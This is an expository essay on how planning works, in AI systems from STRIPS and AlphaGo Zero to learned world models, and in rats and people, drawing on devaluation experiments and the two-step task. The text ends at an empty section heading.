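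1. Pushing C would get it away from c, but the robot has to be at c to push it.
2. Going to c would put the robot there, and it can set off from a straight away. STRIPS puts this trip first in the plan and updates its model.
3. The robot can now push C somewhere. STRIPS leaves the destination blank.
4. B still has to get to k. The robot can push it there, but only from b.
5. After pushing C, the robot will be wherever C ends up. If STRIPS fills in the blank with b, the robot will already be next to B.

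The plan is to go from a to c, push C to b, and push B to k. Steps 1 and 4 are backward chaining, while steps 2, 3 and 5 run forward, applying actions to the model to predict their results. The robot does not move during any of these steps. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator, which changes the model, from the routine of the same name, which drives the motors.

STRIPS ranks situations only by whether they satisfy the goal. It also assumes that its lists are right and that nothing moves unless the robot moves it. If someone carries B away while the robot is pushing C, the last step of the plan fails.

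In 1970, Nilsson and Fikes hoped that their planner, STRIPS, would eventually store the solution to a problem as a new operator with its own preconditions and effects. The program could then reuse the whole solution without searching for it again.

### Looking ahead in games

In chess, a forecast has to account for an opponent who wants the opposite result. The standard method, minimax, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the player. Suppose a player is considering two moves and the opponent has two replies to each. The numbers are estimates of how good each resulting position is for the player.

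| Player's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance the knight | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Castle | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Advancing the knight could lead to the best position, but the opponent would choose a reply that leaves the player worse off than castling, so the player castles. In a deeper tree, the program starts from the final positions and works back to the current one, taking the lowest value wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever the player does.

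The choice of move depends on how the player expects the opponent to reply, as well as on how the player ranks positions. Against someone who replied at random, advancing the knight would average 5.5 and castling 4.5, so the player should advance the knight. Minimax is therefore sound against a strong opponent but too cautious against a weak one.

For decades, chess programs judged positions with formulas that people wrote, based largely on counting pieces. This worked badly for Go, which has far more legal moves and no simple way to judge a position. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Given a board position, its neural network assigns each move a probability and estimates who will win. A tree search then explores possible futures by repeatedly following moves that have turned out best so far,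 or that the network rates highly but the search has barely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into the scores of the moves that led there. The program then plays the move it has explored most.

DeepMind measured what the search adds by having the network choose moves without it. The full program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score ten times as many points as the weaker. The network alone was rated 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the full program. Yet the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. That version used search and was rated 3,144.

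The comparison isolates the value of searching during a game, because the network is the same in both cases. It doesn't show how well a machine could play if it had also trained without search. During training, the network learned to predict which moves the search would choose, and the search improved as the network did. Much of the skill behind those 3,055 points therefore came from earlier searches.

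AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules of Go, so its forecasts of the next position were always right. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2020, had to learn a world model as well. One part of MuZero turns what it observes into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and any reward, and a third proposes moves and estimates how good the state is. DeepMind trained the internal state only to support good predictions of rewards, moves and results, not to reproduce the board. Even so, MuZero slightly outperformed its predecessor AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and the Japanese game shogi.

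Search helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari video games. In Go, giving it 50 seconds per move instead of a tenth of a second raised its rating by more than 1,000 points. In Atari, it played well without search, and adding search helped only a little. DeepMind suggested that by the end of training, the network had absorbed most of the benefit of searching.

### Chess without search

Anian Ruoss and colleagues, also at DeepMind, took this much further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They collected 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches, estimate the chance of winning, spending 50 milliseconds on each position and on each legal move. Then they trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score. In fast games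 against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

The network's output is a cached action value, although it can score moves in positions it has never seen. Stockfish did the planning beforehand, and the network stores a compressed version of the results. Ruoss and colleagues came to describe this as amortised planning, since one large computation in advance replaces a search on every move. The network copies Stockfish imperfectly, and in their tournament between programs it was rated about 2,300, compared with about 2,700 for Stockfish with its 50 milliseconds.

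Some of the network's mistakes are typical of systems that rely on stored scores. In a completely winning position, many moves have a score close to 100 per cent, so the network may keep playing such moves without ever giving checkmate. For the games on Lichess, the researchers had Stockfish choose between the moves when this happened. The network also receives only the current board as input, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which lets the opponent claim a draw.

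A rule change would show the difference between the two programs more clearly. Suppose stalemate, normally a draw, counted as a win for the side that forces it. A programmer could change one line in Stockfish, and its next search would score any stalemate it reached under the new rule, though its estimates for unfinished positions would still be somewhat wrong. The network has no such line, so it would keep treating stalemate as a draw until someone retrained it.

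According to Arbital, a machine imitating a human planner "must be representing consequentialism inside itself somewhere". The chess network imitates a planner about as closely as any machine has, and nobody wrote a search into it. It might still have learned to search during training, and researchers have reported signs of look-ahead inside another chess network. But it might instead recognise patterns that usually go with winning. A rating of 2,895 is compatible with either, so strong play alone can't support Arbital's claim. Strong play in a game as hard as chess suggests that a lot of computation went into the machine's choices, but it doesn't show whether that computation happened during the game or years before.

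### Robots without a central model

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that STRIPS-style robots worked only because their builders had simplified their surroundings. He built his own robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one might send it towards something interesting, overriding the layers below when necessary. No layer maintained a full model of the room. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again whenever it needs to.

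One of these robots, Herbert, wandered through the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand closed. Neither action depended on a message that the robot had found a can, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. A program following a fixed plan would have had to stop and work out why the can was already in its hand.

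Brooks's approach worked best for jobs that never change. To give Herbert a new goal, such as leaving the cans in one room until a meeting was over, somebody would have had to design another layer. The first Roomba vacuum cleaners, from a company Brooks co-founded, cleaned floors without a map by bouncing off furniture and following walls. In 2015 the company added a camera and a map so the machine could cover a floor systematically and return to where it had stopped.

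### Pengi and the stack of blocks

The most thorough attack on planning came from Philip Agre and David Chapman, two other researchers at MIT. In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) objects that artificial intelligence had treated everyday life as a series of problems that people solve by making plans and carrying them out. He thinks that life is mostly routine and that people improvise, continually redeciding what to do. They use plans, but only as one resource among many. He also found the planning view frustrating to argue against, because a determined defender can describe any behavior as following a plan. Utility functions over complete histories have the same weakness, since any behavior can be described as maximizing one.

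Agre and Chapman's program Pengi plays a video game called Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). A plan made ten moves ahead would be out of date almost at once. Pengi identifies things by their relation to itself and to what it is doing. It uses something like "the bee that is chasing me", which refers to whichever bee is doing that at the time, instead of keeping a record for each numbered bee. Agre and Chapman (1987) describe the result in *Pengi* as "complex, apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world.

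People usually call Pengi a reactive system, meaning one that responds only to what it senses at the moment. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, rejects the label because Pengi keeps track of a few places in the scene, so it may act differently on the same sensor readings. He was answering Matthew Ginsberg, who had argued that reactive systems can't work on a large scale. If a machine needs a stored response to every combination of sensor readings, the number of responses grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Twenty yes-or-no sensors allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion.

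Ginsberg's test case was to stack labelled blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". In a day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that solves a more general version by copying any stack that someone gives it as a model. His demonstration has 45 blocks and about 10^56 possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. A circuit of only 152 logic gates makes its decisions and directs a simple visual system that can place a handful of markers on the scene and move them.

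Blockhead first marks the bottom block of the model, then finds and marks another block with the same letter. It moves a third marker up from there to the top of whatever is piled on that block. It puts the pile on the table, one block at a time, and then adds the matching block to the new stack. It moves the first marker up one block and repeats these steps until that marker is over empty space. Blockhead never distinguishes most of the 10^56 arrangements, because it puts any blocks that are in the way on the table, whichever they are.

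Chapman's answer to Ginsberg is convincing. The counting argument applies to responses that follow no pattern, and it would equally show that vision is impossible. But Blockhead succeeds because Chapman himself worked out a procedure that always leads to a copy and built it into the circuit, so the machine doesn't need to forecast what its moves will achieve. If someone asked for the copy in as few moves as possible, the circuit would still clear blocks in the same way. A planner could rank plans by their number of moves, although with 45 blocks the search might be hopelessly long.

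Chapman thinks the best criticisms of Pengi are that it works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice and can't recognize some kinds of new situation. He hoped that machines able to learn skills would overcome all three problems. He also grants that many tasks require making and using plans.

He and Agre object to working out a long plan, of the kind STRIPS was designed to produce, and then executing it mechanically. This is narrower than consequentialist cognition. A chess program that searches afresh before every move also keeps deciding what to do now, and Agre allows that improvising may involve ideas about the future. Pengi's success shows that a machine can play a fast game without a fixed plan and, separately, that it can do so without an explicit world model.

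### Learned world models on robots

Recent planning robots follow part of Agre's advice by looking again after each movement. V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, learned how scenes tend to develop from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained an extended version on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms to predict the effects of an arm's movements. Like MuZero, it predicts an internal summary of the future scene rather than an image of it.

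A person gives the robot a goal by showing it a photograph of the result they want. The program simulates hundreds of possible movements in its model and compares each predicted scene with the photograph. It keeps the movements whose predicted scenes match best, generates similar ones and repeats this several times. The arm makes the best movement, and then the program takes a new camera image and plans again. The researchers tested the robot in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to its training. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in about 80 per cent of attempts, and did so with a box in about 65 per cent. Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan, which would have been too slow for Pengi to survive in its game.

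V-JEPA 2 learned what its actions do, but for these longer tasks it relied on the researchers to supply additional photographs of intermediate stages, such as the hand holding the cup. GPS and STRIPS could find such subgoals automatically, but only because people had described every action in logic.

A machine can learn a world model and still not plan while it acts. Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings and practised inside that model. It became the first program to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, without practising in the game itself. When it plays, it follows the policy it learned without comparing possible futures, so like the chess network, it uses the results of earlier forecasts.

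### A habit and a plan in one machine

Chapman doubted that it would help to combine fast stored responses with flexible planning in one machine. He thought planning took so much computation, and reactive systems looked so little ahead, that the combination would have both faults.

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMS, a hybrid of this kind built to control simulated people in a three-dimensional house. Its habitual controller has a list of cues paired with responses, chosen to suit each character from 571 everyday habits in published research. When the situation is similar enough to a cue, the controller proposes the paired response, favoring stronger habits. The goal-directed controller uses a language model to generate several possible actions, predict what each would lead to and score the results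 against the current goal.

An arbiter then adds up the case for each action:

drive = w × forecast value + (1 − w) × habit strength

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The weight w is the character's general inclination to plan. Stress, tiredness or having too much to think about reduces it. Suppose a character is making dinner and its w is 0.6. Chopping the vegetables has a forecast value of 0.9 and no habit strength. Picking up the phone has a forecast value of 0.3 and a habit strength of 0.8. Chopping scores 0.54 and the phone scores 0.50, so the character chops. If stress reduces w to 0.42, chopping falls to 0.38 and the phone rises to 0.59.

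If the phone's battery is dead, picking it up has a forecast value of 0. The calm character still chops, and the stressed one still picks up the phone because the habit alone contributes 0.46. Habits behave the same way in outcome devaluation, and here the reason is visible in the formula.

GEMS makes convincing characters. Bao and colleagues asked 94 people to compare its behaviour with that of other systems and real people, and to choose whichever looked more human. GEMS did better than a version with only the goal-directed controller. Against real human behaviour, participants chose GEMS 43.4 per cent of the time in one comparison and 46.3 per cent in another, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

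This doesn't answer Chapman, since GEMS saves no effort by having habits. The goal-directed controller forecasts a value for the habitual action too, so the program does all its planning even when it then acts on habit. The characters also tended to complete their tasks more efficiently when they relied more on planning. To save effort, a hybrid would have to decide whether to plan before it started planning.

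The results also don't show that stress makes people fall back on habits. The share of habitual actions rose from 41 to 53 per cent in stressed or otherwise strained characters, but Bao and colleagues had written that effect into the arbiter, based on earlier studies of people. When they removed it, strain hardly changed the share. GEMS also can't show how repetition turns a planned action into a habit, because its habits came from a list.

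### From built planners to brains

These machines show that consequentialist cognition requires nothing mysterious, because every step of it is in their code. They also show that its parts can be separated. A user can give STRIPS a new goal without changing its operators. AlphaGo Zero still played strongly after DeepMind removed its search, and in MuZero DeepMind replaced the rules with a model the program had learned. With V-JEPA 2, people chose the subgoals. A creature could therefore have some of these parts without the others, or lose one and keep the rest.

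Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems and compared the transcripts with the steps that GPS took. Many of the steps matched, and they took this as support for GPS as a theory of human thinking. The support came from what the students said, and GPS only supplied a precise hypothesis to test. However well a program performs, it shows just one way to produce a behaviour, and Blockhead and the chess network show that other ways can be very different. Finding out which way a brain or a trained network resembles requires experiments on that brain or network.

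## Experiments on animals

Experimenters can't directly observe how a rat chooses its actions, so they change something that a planner would take into account and see whether the rat's behavior changes. The early experiments addressed stimulus-response theories like Clark Hull's. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that supporters of these theories liked to compare the brain to a telephone switchboard. Hull held that only reward could strengthen the links between stimulus and response, which implies that a rat could learn nothing useful from a maze with no reward in it.

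### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. A third group found food only from day 11 onwards.

By day 12, after one meal in the maze, the late-fed rats did as well as the rats that had eaten there every day, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*. They later did better, according to Ormrod's *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (2008). If learning needed food, they should have shown no improvement until after day 11, and then improved only as slowly as the always-fed rats had at the beginning. Tolman proposed that the late-fed rats had learned the layout while wandering but had no reason to use it until food appeared. Psychologists call this latent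 learning.

Cached action values can't easily explain such a fast change. If the rat updates the value of each turn only from what comes next, one meal raises the value of the last turn, and the values of earlier turns take many more runs to rise. The rat could instead raise the value of every turn it made on the way to the meal, but it was still making wrong turns on day 11, so it would have raised the value of those too.

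Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to the common claim that these experiments prove that learning needs no reinforcement. He seems to be right, since Ormrod notes that even the unfed rats improved somewhat, so something may have been rewarding them, perhaps getting out of the maze. But whether learning needs a reward is separate from whether the rats used what they knew once food made it useful.

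Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, put food in the left arm of a Y-shaped maze and water in the right. For seven days, each rat made two trips a day to each side. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty during this training, and after every run, whichever way they had gone, they went back to a cage with other rats. Then the experimenters made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite. Both arms had led to the same reward, the return to other rats, so the rats could not have used a score based on past rewards to choose between them.

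### The shortcut that rarely replicates

Tolman believed that rats form a map of their surroundings and can use it to work out routes they have never taken. In 1946 he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths that fanned out from the same platform. Of the 53 rats that chose, 19 took the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. Textbooks still present this as a classic result.

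*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 13 published studies of this maze, including the original. In only 17 per cent of their 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people did the subjects take the shortcut more often than chance. In 32 per cent, they favoured paths next to the one they already knew. Among other peculiarities, the original experiment had a lamp behind the food, and if a rat chose one of the six leftmost paths, which led away from the food, Tolman's team counted its next choice instead. Duvelle and Grieves don't think any of these peculiarities fully explains why later studies got different results.

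This is a good reason to doubt that rats readily plan new routes from a map, at least after the few training runs Tolman gave them. It doesn't undermine the evidence for latent learning, because Tolman and Honzik's rats only had to choose among passages they had already explored.

### Chicks that chased their food

Mazes have another weakness as a test of planning. Many animals approach whatever they associate with food, and they may do so without having learned what their own movements achieve. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where this tendency worked against them. They had learned to eat from a particular cup, and in the runway the cup moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast. A chick that started a metre from the cup and walked a metre towards it ended up two metres away, while walking a metre in the other direction let the cup catch up with it.

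The chicks kept chasing the cup and did not learn to walk away from it. A planner that understood the runway would have turned round. Nobody would have noticed this failure in a farmyard, where chicks get food by walking towards it. The sight of the cup seems to have triggered the approach, whether or not approaching brought food. Psychologists call such a response Pavlovian because it depends on a learned link between a signal and food, as did the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. Spence and Lippitt's hungry rats might also have been drawn towards the arm they associated with food. Partly for this reason, later researchers preferred actions such as pressing a lever, which do not simply take the animal closer to its food.

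### Making the food worth less

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats press a lever because they expect a particular food. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing and received another whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, so that they became averse to it. A control group was made averse to the free food in the same way. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

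Rats with an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing a lever pressed it less than the control rats did. They must have learned something that connected pressing with that food in particular. General sickness can't explain the difference, because both groups had been through the same illness. A stored score for pressing can't explain it either, because the rats had not had a bad result from pressing the lever. The result was the same in one experiment where the rats met the two foods on separate days and in another where the foods alternated within each session.

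The final test has to be unrewarded. If the lever still delivered food, a rat that relied only on a stored score would find the food unpleasant, lower the score and press less, so it would soon look like a planner. *Stimulus control of habits* reports rats that would have misled an experimenter who used a rewarded test. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one when no pellets came, but they pressed less once pressing produced pellets again.

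A rewarded test is still useful afterwards to check that the aversion worked. Adams and Dickinson ran one and found that the control group was about as averse to the free food as the other group was to the earned food.

Even the rats that no longer wanted the food still pressed the lever to some extent. *minor action puzzle*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Dickinson's later comment that he and Adams suspected this remaining pressing was habit. If so, one rat can press the same lever partly for the food and partly from habit.

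### Belief and desire

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed: it must depend on a belief that the action causes the outcome, and on a present desire for that outcome. Hershberger's chicks presumably wanted the food, but they did not adjust their walking according to its effects.

Contingency degradation tests the belief that pressing produces food. Suppose that in any second when a rat presses, it has a 1 in 20 chance of getting food. The experimenter then starts giving it free food, with the same 1 in 20 chance in each second when it doesn't press. Food follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. In a version that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1998, rats performed two actions for two different foods, and then one of the foods also came free. The rats cut back mainly on the action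 that earned that food. Comparing two actions helps rule out the possibility that free food simply distracts rats, which would reduce both actions.

I don't think the degradation test alone establishes that the rat has a belief. Free food keeps arriving during the test, so a rat that stored one score for pressing and another for waiting would gradually press less as the waiting score rose. The rat can't relearn this way in the devaluation test, because no food is given. The two tests are more convincing together, because devaluation shows that the rat's pressing depends on a particular food, and degradation shows that it also depends on whether pressing makes that food more likely.

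### The rat has to taste the difference

Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten that food while full. He and Dickinson call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal learns how much an outcome is worth by consuming it.

Illness can work the same way. Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar solution in a single session and made them ill immediately afterwards. In a later test, only the rats that had tasted the solution again since the illness pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson argue that the illness changed how the sugar would taste, and that the rats had to discover this by tasting it. If the rats had learned that sugar leads to sickness, the one illness should have been enough to make them press less.

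But Robert Rescorla got a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one of the foods was followed by illness a single time, they cut back on the action that had earned it, without tasting that food again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suspected that the results differed because of how close the action came to the food. Rats in the earlier Cambridge experiments had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. Rescorla's rats had no panel, so the lever or chain was their last step before eating.

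Researchers trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for sugar solution. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the others did the reverse. Immediately after the session, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, which in earlier experiments had been too late to put rats off the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, both groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second much less. A difference that large would appear by chance about 4 times in 1,000. In another experiment, all the rats were made ill immediately after the session, and half tasted the sugar again before the test. Those that tasted it performed the first action less than those that hadn't, but the groups did not differ on the second action.

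Balleine and colleagues conclude that a Pavlovian process influences the action nearest the food, while the earlier action depends on what the rat has learned by tasting the food. A drop in responding after the food is devalued is therefore weaker evidence of a goal when the action comes just before eating. Devaluation can also reduce one of these responses without reducing the other in the same animal. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing for a food that had made them ill, although the same aversion cut their visits to the food cup to 39 per cent of the earlier level. Rats without the aversion visited the cup slightly more than before.

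The rats seem to forecast which food an action will bring, but to rank that food by a stored value that they update by eating it. The commuter, by contrast, could work out that getting soaked mattered more as soon as she heard that she would be meeting clients. The rats' way of choosing still fits the definition of consequentialist cognition, which doesn't restrict where the ranking comes from. But it limits how far ahead a rat can plan, because the rat can't allow for a change in its appetite that it has never experienced with that food.

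### When an action becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams reported that after he devalued a food, rats that had earned it with 100 lever presses pressed less, while rats that had earned it with 500 pressed as much as before. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, cite a long series of replications and explain the result with a model in which an animal forecasts when the likely improvement in its choice is worth the delay. After long training, the animal's stored scores have become reliable, so forecasting is no longer worth the time.

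Dickinson argued in 1985 that the amount of training does not itself cause habits. A novice rat sometimes presses a lot and sometimes hardly at all, so it can notice that food depends on pressing. After long training it presses at a steady rate and rarely sees what happens when it doesn't press. The rule for delivering food should therefore matter too. If every twentieth press produces a pellet, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets one pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 40 times gets two. If the first press after each minute has passed produces a pellet instead, both rats get about one a minute. Dickinson noted that when pressing faster brings little extra food, even brief training tends to produce habits.

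Long training does not always make responding insensitive to devaluation. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported an exception in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats still pressed less for alcohol if they had drunk some beforehand, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Some rats became more sensitive to devaluation over time and others less.

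Animals can also become insensitive to a reward's value very early in training. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes a procedure in which a lever slides into the cage to begin each trial. After one session, rats pressed less when they had already had their fill of the reward, but within a few sessions they no longer did. The signal at the start of each trial may have provided a clear cue for a habit. *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* reports that mice of one inbred strain ate less of a food that had made them ill but pressed for it as often as mice that had not been ill. The number of repetitions is evidently a poor guide to whether an animal is acting from habit.

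An animal that ignores devaluation has not necessarily formed a habit. Heavily trained rats may press just as much after eating the food on a full stomach. Follow-up experiments traced this to how often the rats had eaten the food while hungry, rather than to how often they had pressed. When the rats ate more of it on a full stomach, they pressed less, so they still cared about the outcome, and a few meals had been too little to change how much they valued it. Researchers also infer habit when they find no difference between groups, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

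### Removing one kind of control

If goal-directed action and habit depend on different parts of the brain, damage should be able to remove one and leave the other. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau tested this in 2003 with two neighbouring areas at the front of the rat brain. They trained each rat a lot on one response and a little on another, then devalued a food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. Undamaged rats adjusted only the response they had practised less. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex adjusted neither response, while those with damage to the infralimbic cortex adjusted both.

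Infralimbic damage had the opposite effect to prelimbic damage, removing the habit and leaving forecasting working. This is evidence against the explanation that forecasting is harder than habit, so any injury impairs it first. The prelimbic results alone would have fit that explanation.

Henry Yin and colleagues found a similar division in the striatum, deeper in the brain. In 2004 they trained rats in a way that normally produces habits. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum pressed less when the food lost its value, while undamaged rats did not. In 2005 the team damaged the back of the dorsomedial striatum, and the rats' pressing no longer changed after either devaluation or contingency degradation. The loss of both signs of goal-directed action suggests that the belief and desire tests measure parts of one system.

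Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex in rats that had already formed a habit. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again. They had therefore kept their knowledge of the outcome, but the habit had prevented them from using it.

### Whether rats compare alternatives

A rat that passes the devaluation test has used some representation of the outcome, but it may not have searched among possible actions. The lever might make it think of sugar, and the disgust this thought now causes might stop it from pressing. The rat would then have forecast and judged the result of pressing without considering any other action. Experiments with two actions don't fully settle the matter, because each action could have its own link to its own food, and the rat could perform the action whose link excites it more.

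Tolman distinguished degrees of foresight. *Ambivalent Tolman* quotes him suggesting that an animal might represent the immediate results of an act and just "feel" whether they were promising. An animal of "a superior type" might also represent what it could do next, what would follow from that, and so on. Outcome devaluation with a single lever requires only the simpler kind of foresight.

He looked for signs that rats compared their options before choosing. At choice points, they often hesitated and looked back and forth. Once they had learned which of two doors was correct, they did this more when the doors were hard to tell apart, as people do. But a rat might look back and forth just to see the doors better.

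In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a part of the brain where many cells each fire when a rat is in a particular place. When a rat paused at a junction, cells for places further along one path sometimes fired in order, followed by cells for places along the other, although the rat had not moved. This looks like generating options and forecasting where each one leads. To show that the rat chose by comparing the options, researchers would need to disrupt or alter those sequences and find that its choice changed as expected if it were comparing them.

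## Experiments on people

An experimenter can explain a game to a person in a few minutes and have her play it hundreds of times. If the rewards in the game keep changing a little, each round tests whether she is looking ahead. Devaluing a rat's food usually gives only one such test.

### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the best-known game of this kind. In each round, the player picks one of two symbols, A or B, and moves to one of two "rooms", shown on the screen as different colours. Suppose A leads to the pink room 70 per cent of the time and to the blue room 30 per cent, while B does the reverse. In the room she picks one of two more symbols and wins either some money or nothing. The chance of winning with each of these symbols drifts between 25 and 75 per cent, so she has to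 keep learning. The researchers told players that the odds of reaching each room never changed and that each first symbol usually led to a different room, but players had to learn which symbol went with which room.

The revealing rounds are those in which the first symbol leads to the unusual room. Suppose a player values every symbol at 0.5 and picks A. It happens to take her to the blue room, where she picks a symbol and wins a prize worth 1. Suppose also that each result moves a score halfway towards what happened. If she uses cached action values, the win raises her score for A. If she is a planner, it raises her score for the blue symbol from 0.5 to 0.75, and she then forecasts where A and B would take her:

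| How she chooses | Worth of A | Worth of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 | 0.5 | A |
| Planning | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675 | B |

The planner switches because B is the better way to get back to the blue room. If A had taken her to the pink room as usual and she had won there, she would have picked A again using either method.

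Seventeen adults played 201 rounds each, and their choices fitted neither method alone. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, which a pure planner would not do after an unusual transition. But the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition was usual, which someone using only cached values would ignore. Fourteen players clearly showed the first effect and ten the second, including seven who showed both.

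Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that blends the two scores:

worth = w × planned score + (1 − w) × cached score

The median w was 0.39, which gives planning 39 per cent of the weight and cached values 61 per cent. With that weight, the player in the example would score A at 0.68 and B at 0.57, so she would stay with A. She would switch only if w were above 0.71. (The cached scores in the study were slightly more complicated, because arriving in a good room could also raise the score for A.) The formula blends the scores in every round, so a weight of 0.39 doesn't mean that people planned in 39 per cent of rounds, though someone who planned in only some rounds could produce a similar average.

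The players lay in a brain scanner during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when a reward is better or worse than predicted, reflected both cached and planned values, although Daw and colleagues had expected it to reflect only cached ones. The planned part was larger in players whose choices showed more planning. This makes it less likely that the brain has two separate systems that compete only at the moment of choice. Daw and colleagues suggest that forecasts may help to train the cached values, so that a person can later act on the results of planning without planning again. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches in much the same way.

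### Mimics and misunderstandings

The test depends on cached values and planning producing different patterns, but critics have shown that each can produce the other's pattern. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that a system that makes no forecasts can look like a planner under some conditions. For example, a player might learn the rule "when the blue room has been giving rewards, pick B". After the win in the blue room, she would pick B, as a planner would, but without having to think about where B leads.

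*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that prevents this by occasionally swapping the usual destinations of the two first choices. Anyone following the old rule then keeps heading for the wrong room, while a planner can adjust as soon as she notices the swap. In the original task the destinations never swapped, so its results can't exclude such a rule. A player who had been told how the game works might even have worked out the rule by forecasting once, early on, and then stopped forecasting.

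Small changes to the task can also make a learner appear to plan when it does not. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) gives an example in which a learner that uses only cached values shows the dependence on unusual transitions that researchers usually attribute to planning. Many laboratories have altered the task, so the same result may mean different things in different studies.

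In 2020 the same two researchers argued in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that the opposite mistake is also common. They explained the rules much more fully, using a story that gave a reason for every event. In one version, the player flies to a mountain on a magic carpet, and the wind sometimes blows her to the wrong one. People who heard the fuller instructions mostly planned their choices and showed little or no sign of using simple cached values. The researchers also found that many people given ordinary instructions misunderstood the game, and showed that a planner with a wrong world model can seem to mix planning with cached values. Suppose a player believes that picking A brings luck in whichever room she reaches. After winning in the blue room, she picks A again because of this false belief, but her choice is the same as if she were using a cached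 score.

A fuller explanation may also have encouraged people to plan when they otherwise would not have. They had little reason to plan in the original game, because the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* indicate that planning earns hardly more there than cached values do. So the 2020 results show that people can play this game mostly by planning, but not that they normally do.

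Other evidence suggests that people do use cached values. One rival explanation is that players plan, but choose whole sequences of actions, such as "left, then right", and repeat a sequence that has just won. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports signs of both in experiments designed to tell them apart.

I think the original reading is still right that many people use what they know about where the first choice leads, and this is the part of it that has held up best. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which planning scores from this task also predict how people respond to outcome devaluation, while scores for cached values do not. The 61 and 39 per cent therefore describe how 17 people played one game under one set of instructions, and the 61 per cent does not measure how habitual people are.

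### Attempts to create habits

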